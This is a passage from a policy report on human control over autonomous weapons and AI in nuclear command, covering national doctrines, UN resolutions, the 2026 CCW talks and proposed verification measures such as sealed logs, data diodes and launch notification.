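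Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* gives a more precise account, in which the president can create the command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that such legislation is doubtful.

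The command's approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces quickly, which does not change who may authorise an attack. But a similar command proposed in the Senate draft would also develop doctrine, so the organisation responsible for fielding autonomous weapons quickly could write the rules for their use.

### British, Chinese, Russian, Israeli and NATO rules

Britain's 2022 policy on AI in defence rejects weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". People can be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits before it is used. Like the American phrase, the British wording lets the amount of time for human involvement depend on the circumstances. The British policy is more explicit than the American one that setting limits in advance can count as human control.

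China has proposed banning only a very small category of autonomous weapons. Its 2022 paper for the UN talks describes unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their operation, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond human expectations. A weapon would apparently need all five features to be banned. A drone that hunts people by itself would not meet the description if its operator could switch it off, even if the operator could not see what it was attacking. China would accept other autonomous weapons if they were under human control and their use complied with the laws of war.

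Russia accepts human control in principle but insists that each state should choose the method. Its papers for the UN talks mention limits on targets, area and duration, and an operator's ability to intervene. In practice it has resisted firm requirements. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* relays a *Washington Post* report that both countries' delegations objected in 2026 to a requirement in a draft UN text for a person to verify AI-selected targets before a strike, and had it removed. The headline is misleading, since neither country changed its own rules.

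Israel has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Its delegates at the UN have preferred "human judgment" to "meaningful human control" and have argued that people exercise judgment when they design, program, test and approve a weapon as well as when they use it. For decision-support software, the military says analysts must verify each target independently. This rule is stronger on paper than most of the others because it covers the information behind a decision as well as the authority to make it. The military has published no minimum time for verification, which is the central issue in the allegation of 20-second checks.

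NATO's AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, commits its members to principles that include accountability, traceability and "governability", which means that people can detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate the system. The principles are political commitments, and each ally applies them through its own rules.

### Responsibility without time

| Rule | Who is responsible | Effect on time |
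|---|---|---|
| US formula on "informing and executing" | People in the warning and launch steps | No minimum |
| Section 1638 | People who carry out the president's order | No minimum |
| Britain's notice to fire | Not its subject | Adds days before a launch |
| US bar on lowering missile alert | Not its subject | Keeps the deadline in minutes |
| Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators | Limits how long a weapon acts without new input |
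| April 2026 targeting doctrine | Commanders | Expects faster targeting |
| British policy on AI weapons | People who supervise or set limits | Varies with the circumstances |
| NATO principles | States and individuals | Requires an off switch, but not time to use it |

The Senate draft would improve on the current American rules for conventional weapons. It would require designers to give operators adequate monitoring data, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and a way to return to manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of how weapons selected their targets and a register of failures and near misses. Investigators could use those records to check whether operators had time to intervene. But as the Arms Control Association describes it, the draft sets no minimum time for intervention, so a weapon with a hold-fire button that nobody could press in time might still comply.

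A minimum would be impractical for missile defence but easy to write for planned strikes. If regulations required 30 minutes of independent checking for each target, ten reviewers working eight-hour shifts could approve at most

(10 × 8 × 60) / 30 = 160

targets a day. Commanders who wanted more would have to add reviewers or show that a shorter check caught as many errors. Some would answer that a fixed number is arbitrary and that a moving target may disappear in half an hour. Different minimums for fixed and moving targets would meet much of that objection, and a reviewer could still spend the 30 minutes carelessly. None of the rules in the table contains a limit of this kind.

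## What have states agreed, and can it be checked?

Like the national rules, international agreements do not guarantee a president or a gunner a minimum time to judge. Governments have discussed the problem in separate talks on nuclear readiness, AI in nuclear command, and autonomous weapons. Most of the resulting texts are not binding, and those that mention human control let each government define the term.

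### Nuclear readiness

The UN General Assembly first adopted a resolution on the operational readiness of nuclear weapons in 2007, calling for practical steps towards taking them all off high alert. That year 139 states voted for it and only the United States, Britain and France voted against, because they did not accept that existing alert levels made accidental use more likely. Russia later voted against it too. Britain's vote is the hardest to explain, since its own missiles had been at several days' notice to fire for nine years.

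India has sponsored a resolution on nuclear danger every year since 1998. It calls for a review of nuclear doctrines and for de-alerting and de-targeting, and asks the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to act. India is not one of the five, so the request does not cover its own forces. About 50 states usually vote against the resolution, most of them NATO members or other American allies.

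These resolutions are recommendations, so a government can ignore one without breaking any law. The Assembly also adopts a great many of them, including 72 texts on disarmament and security in two meetings in December 2024, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. The votes show which governments object to lower readiness, but they are poor evidence of what any government will do.

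The NPT is binding and obliges its members to pursue negotiations on ending the nuclear arms race, but it does not mention alert levels. In 2010, its members agreed by consensus on a 64-point action plan. Action 5 calls on the nuclear-weapon states to consider the "legitimate interest" of other states in reducing the operational status of nuclear weapons, so a government could comply by considering the idea and rejecting it.

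Britain restated its notice to fire in a draft report under Actions 20 and 21 of the same plan, which deal with reporting. The notice period had been public since 1998, so the report revealed little, but it put the claim into a formal document that other members can ask about. They still cannot inspect a submarine on patrol to check the claim.

The NPT's 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had, so the 2010 plan remains the most recent detailed agreement. In October a General Assembly committee adopted a Japan-led resolution calling on the nuclear-weapon states to "fully implement their obligations". Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that 150 countries supported it, seven opposed it, including China and Russia, and the United States and France abstained.

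New START was the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range forces. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but either side could have kept all of them on alert. Its expiry in February 2026 therefore didn't directly shorten anyone's decision time. The two countries did lose a legal right to information about each other's forces, which helps a government judge whether its rival is preparing for war. *From declaration to feasibility*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, notes that they still carry out several risk-reduction measures negotiated during the Cold War.

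### AI and nuclear command

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government published its own account of the meeting, and the statement is not part of a treaty. It covers the decision but not the warnings, briefings and options that lead to it, so it is compatible with US Strategic Command's use of AI. The command's head said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

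The UN General Assembly went further a year later in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over their nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not autonomously initiate decisions on nuclear use, and invites them to tell other governments how they carry out those policies.

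The resolution is no more binding than the ones on readiness, despite the word "demands". Its preamble warns that AI could shorten "action and response windows", but the paragraphs that follow do not call for a minimum length for those windows.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, says every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

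France and Britain voted against the resolution even though they support human control. The resolution quotes their policy of keeping humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which is in some ways more specific than anything the Assembly asked for. RSIS attributes the pattern of votes to the nuclear states' concern about outside regulation of their weapons. The United States and Russia also opposed a broader resolution on military AI that passed in committee by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. They therefore probably objected in part to the UN setting any rules for military AI.

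A nuclear state could also object to the text on practical grounds. It covers the whole command system, much of which has been automated for decades, without defining "control" or "oversight". Governments that followed it would have to publish procedures they normally keep secret. It also describes these measures as temporary, "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", an aim that nuclear states are reluctant to tie to their operating procedures. These objections are inferred from the wording and do not replace the governments' own explanations.

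The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, but states do not appear to have adopted a successor by early December. RSIS values the resolution mainly for keeping discussion going. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, is more skeptical, citing great-power rivalry and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

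That divide was clear at the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which none of the nine nuclear-armed countries attended. ETV Bharat reported on 5 December 2026 that 75 member states had called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons entirely under human control.

The five NPT nuclear-weapon states also consult among themselves. Their officials met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, but Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that none of the five has described what they discussed. France, which chairs the process, had proposed an agenda of strategic risks, nuclear testing, material for warheads and a future security framework. France did not mention AI, although it could come under strategic risks. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not included in these meetings.

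On 19 November 2026 Xi, Trump and Putin issued a joint declaration after meeting in Shenzhen. The text, published as Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It does not mention AI and sets no date for the dialogue. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

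These three states have most of the world's nuclear weapons, so a dialogue among them could still do more to protect decision time than a resolution they all refuse to support. But China has long resisted arms control talks with Washington. According to ECFR, American and Chinese officials held consultations in November 2023, and China later suspended them over American arms sales to Taiwan.

### What the expert group agreed on autonomous weapons

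The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. If each party independently had a 1% chance of objecting, all 128 would agree about 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸).

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to write a set of "elements" for a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The experts agreed on a text on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The text characterises an autonomous weapon, says that existing international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies, and lists measures for testing, training and accountability.

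The elements require "control and human judgment" so that the use of these weapons complies with the law that applies in armed conflict. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Italy told other delegations that people can exercise both "directly or indirectly", according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A captain who writes a firing rule hours in advance could therefore be exercising control under this text, as under the British and American policies.

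Before Türkiye joined the consensus, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript. Other governments may read the words more strictly, but Türkiye can cite this recorded statement to support its weaker reading.

The chair also recorded an understanding about which weapons the text covers. A "specific group of targets", as distinct from a set of potential targets, is a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation of vehicles. If people name only a category, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which tanks to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous. The same distinction separates a drone whose operator has picked a vehicle from one that searches for any vehicle of that type.

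Several protections did not survive the drafting.

| Provision | Earlier drafts | Final elements |
|---|---|---|
| Control and human judgment | Required, with detailed measures | Required, with less practical guidance |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Required | Removed |
| Use when effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Prohibited | No clear prohibition, according to Brazil |
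| Attacks only on objects that are military by nature | Included in December 2025 | Removed before the last session |

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening widely supported provisions. It says the final version dropped references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons.

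Losing predictability matters most for weapons that act in seconds, because people can set sensible limits in advance only if they know how the weapon will behave within them. If a text accepts indirect control but does not require predictable behaviour, the person who sets the limits is responsible for actions they may not be able to foresee.

*Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains why the last row of the table also matters. A tank or a warship is a military object by nature and stays one. A civilian bus that carries soldiers becomes a lawful target through its use, then stops being one when the soldiers get off. A weapon that selects its target some time after launch is much more likely to make a mistake about the bus. The ICRC also wanted a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target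 people, partly because it doubted that they could reliably spare wounded or surrendering soldiers.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch counts 70 of them as parties to the convention, a majority of its members. The month before, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, had counted 66 parties. At the preparatory meeting, Austria argued that without common rules a "myriad" of national interpretations would undermine international law. New Zealand wanted lasting shared obligations. Supporters also argue that existing law places duties on people and states, so new rules are needed to establish who is accountable when a machine selects the target. ThePrint reported in March that the group's chair had called this one of the main disputes.

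Russia told the same meeting that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war and that each state should choose its own methods of control. This possible reduction in harm is a fair reason not to ban every autonomous weapon, but a poor reason to reject a requirement for predictable behaviour, because a weapon can reliably spare civilians only if it behaves predictably.

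The United States wanted more time to work out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It proposed a mandate of several years, with smaller groups for legal and technical questions. Modifications are difficult to assess because a software update might change how a weapon chooses targets without changing anything visible. Austria had argued earlier in the meeting that another round of discussion would settle none of the issues. The talks had already lasted more than ten years, and the American argument would have been more persuasive if the United States had accepted a deadline for finishing them.

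Singapore's delegate said a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out of it.

The review conference met in Geneva in November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On the last night, treaty supporters gave up the word "protocol" to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

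The final decision gives government experts two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They will also recommend whether it should be binding. Anews, a Turkish news site, quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying the path to a binding instrument is "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution in October, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument.

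The change of verb may matter less than the argument over it suggests. In 2019 Russia sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. But that mandate named a convention as the goal, and the committee could vote. The November decision neither sets a convention as the goal nor allows voting, so any party could agree to an instrument in 2028 and still refuse to make it binding.

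Accounts differ on the American role. Løvold, who supports a treaty, writes that both Russia and the United States got what they wanted. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on *The Guardian*, cites diplomats who accused Russia of acting in bad faith but thought the Americans had looked for a compromise. In both accounts, Washington was unwilling to commit to a binding protocol. The Romanian report is less clear about Europe, since it lists European and NATO states as open to a new protocol but also names Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law. France had said in September that it could accept negotiations.

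Treaty supporters could now negotiate elsewhere, as governments did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. They would avoid the veto but still face Singapore's objection. The United States, Russia and Ukraine never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and Russia and Ukraine have both used these weapons heavily in their war. A treaty limited to willing states would still bind those states and might influence what their companies sell and what their allies buy, but it would not protect soldiers from Russian autonomous drones.

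### Why human control is hard to verify

A treaty can be useful without inspections. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has none, and no army is known to have used such lasers widely since, though armies had little need for them. The Biological Weapons Convention also has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after joining it. A state that believes automation could decide a war has a much stronger motive to cheat than one giving up a weapon it hardly wants.

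Traditional arms control relies on counting things that are large and slow to build. A missile silo takes months or years to build, so a satellite that passes every few days will photograph it long before it is finished. Satellites can't observe human control over an AI system, because that control depends on software and how people use it.

Inspectors would need access to the command system to see the software, and few governments would allow that, because code that shows how a launch order travels also shows an enemy how to block or imitate one. Even for conventional weapons, Türkiye said in September that nothing in the agreed elements should require states to share source code or training data.

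If a government did let inspectors read the code, they could calculate a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program. On later visits they could check that the hash was still the same. But each security update would change it, so the inspectors would have to review the code again every time. They would also need to trust the computer that reports the hash, because a dishonest government could run one program and display the hash of another.

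The operating mode is harder still to monitor, because the same approved software may run in semi-automatic mode today and automatic mode tomorrow. Suppose a state uses a forbidden automatic mode on five days a year, chosen at random, and inspectors make 18 surprise visits of one day each, the number New START allowed. The chance that at least one visit falls on a forbidden day is

1 − (1 − 5/365)¹⁸ ≈ 22%.

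The chance that inspectors find the system in automatic mode is close to zero if the crew can change the mode while the inspectors are still at the gate. It is zero if the state uses automatic mode only in a crisis, when it would probably not admit inspectors anyway.

Inspectors might watch an officer press an approval button and still not know whether the officer had examined the evidence. They would need to know how long the officer had, what other information was available and how often officers refuse approval. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) points out that the "human in the loop" principle has no agreed definition or accountability mechanism, so inspectors would not know which of these facts to look for.

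Governments may also overstate or understate human control over their systems. A government might claim that people decide everything when it has automated a great deal. One that fears an attack on its leaders might prefer its enemies to believe that retaliation is automatic, as North Korea's nuclear law suggests, even if officers would make the decision. Declarations of human control and threats of automatic retaliation are therefore both weak evidence on their own.

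### Partial remedies

Some measures could reduce the uncertainty without proving compliance.

| Measure | What a rival could learn | How a state could undo or evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging procedures | Who is supposed to decide, and when | Change the procedure without saying so |
| Demonstrations | That a procedure with human approval works | Use another procedure in a crisis |
| Sealed records | What the system recorded, after an incident | Record false information at the time |
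| Physical gap between analysis and launch systems | That no visible connection joins them | Install a hidden or temporary link |
| Launch notification | That a particular launch is expected | Stop notifying, or disguise an attack as a test |
| Crisis channel | How the other government explains an event | Lie, or leave the call unanswered |

**Exchanging procedures** is the easiest measure to start. The United States proposed in September that states voluntarily compare how they apply the law of armed conflict to autonomous weapons, and India wanted a forum for discussing how states put the agreed elements into practice. Resolution 80/23 invites something similar for nuclear command. Besides promising a human in the loop, a useful declaration would state which steps need a person's approval, how long that person normally has to decide, who can change the operating mode, and what the system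 does if it loses contact with its commanders.

Such declarations could correct some exaggerated fears even if nobody can fully check them. The Chinese military researchers who suggested that AI might cut the time for an American launch decision to 90 seconds were speculating about a system they cannot see. If the United States declared which steps humans will continue to perform, the researchers might not be convinced, but they could compare the declaration with exercises and intelligence.

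**Demonstrations** have a good precedent in nuclear testing. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites, which helped both governments accept the monitoring rules for a treaty they had signed in 1974 but not yet ratified. Visitors can measure an explosion, but a demonstration of human control shows them only that officers followed a procedure while being watched. Visits are also difficult to arrange at the moment. CNN reported in October 2026 that Washington and Beijing had discussed reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials told Arms Control Today that they had made no such proposal.

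Sealed records would help investigators after something has gone wrong. A weapon or command system could log each recommendation, when it appeared and when a person approved or rejected it. Each day the government would keep the log but give an international body its hash, a short code computed from the log that reveals nothing about tactics. If the weapon later hit a school, the government could release the relevant records, and investigators could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered them since. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a scheme of this kind for autonomous weapons in 2013. The log would show how long the person had to decide, which most existing promises leave out, but the scheme depends on the government choosing to open its records after an embarrassing incident.

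**Physical barriers** are easier to check than code. A government could keep its analysis software on computers with no connection to the launch system, so a person has to carry or retype every order. Or it could use a data diode, a device that lets information travel in only one direction. Inspectors could look at the cables and the diode without reading any software, and connecting the systems later would take more than a change of settings. But inspectors could not rule out a hidden link, and they would need access to some of the most sensitive rooms a military has.

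Daryl Kimball, writing in Arms Control Today, suggests talks on "automated 'firebreaks'" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A software firebreak could react faster than a person, but a rival would find it as hard to verify as the system it is supposed to restrain. A firebreak that physically disconnects a circuit would be more convincing.

**Launch notification** addresses a narrower danger and is already in use. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia give each other at least 24 hours' notice before testing a long-range ballistic missile, including where it will be launched and where it will land. China has its own agreement with Russia but none with the United States. ECFR notes, however, that China voluntarily gave Washington advance notice of missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. ECFR proposes a three-way agreement as one of the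 more feasible results of the Shenzhen declaration.

If warning crews see 50 launches a year that need attention and receive notice of 45, they can spend more of their effort on the other five. Those five will also look more suspicious than they would have among 50 unannounced launches, so a missed notice could itself cause an alarm. In 1995 Norway told Russia about its research rocket in advance, but the message did not reach the radar crews. A notification agreement therefore has to cover how notices get from the foreign ministry to the warning crews. Governments could feed the notices directly into their warning software, as long as crews can still see when an object leaves its announced course.

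The centres that exchange these notices can also serve as crisis channels. The United States and Russia each run a nuclear risk reduction centre around the clock. According to ECFR, Washington used its centre on 11 September 2001 to reassure Moscow that American forces were not preparing to attack Russia. China could set up a similar centre. At the end of 1999, Russian and American officers also monitored missile warning data together at a base in Colorado, in case software that mishandled the change of date raised a false alarm. The two countries then planned a permanent joint centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

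A crisis channel like this is of limited use once missiles seem to be on their way. If a president has seven minutes to decide and a call takes five minutes to connect, translate and answer, the president has two minutes left to judge whether the answer is honest. An ambiguous warning may leave only two minutes in total, which is too short for the call. Crisis channels are much more useful in the hours before a warning, when one side can explain an exercise or an unexpected change in alert, or after an automated weapon has attacked something by mistake.

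Secure lines between governments also depend on the other side answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defense secretary asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, and China's defense ministry declined.
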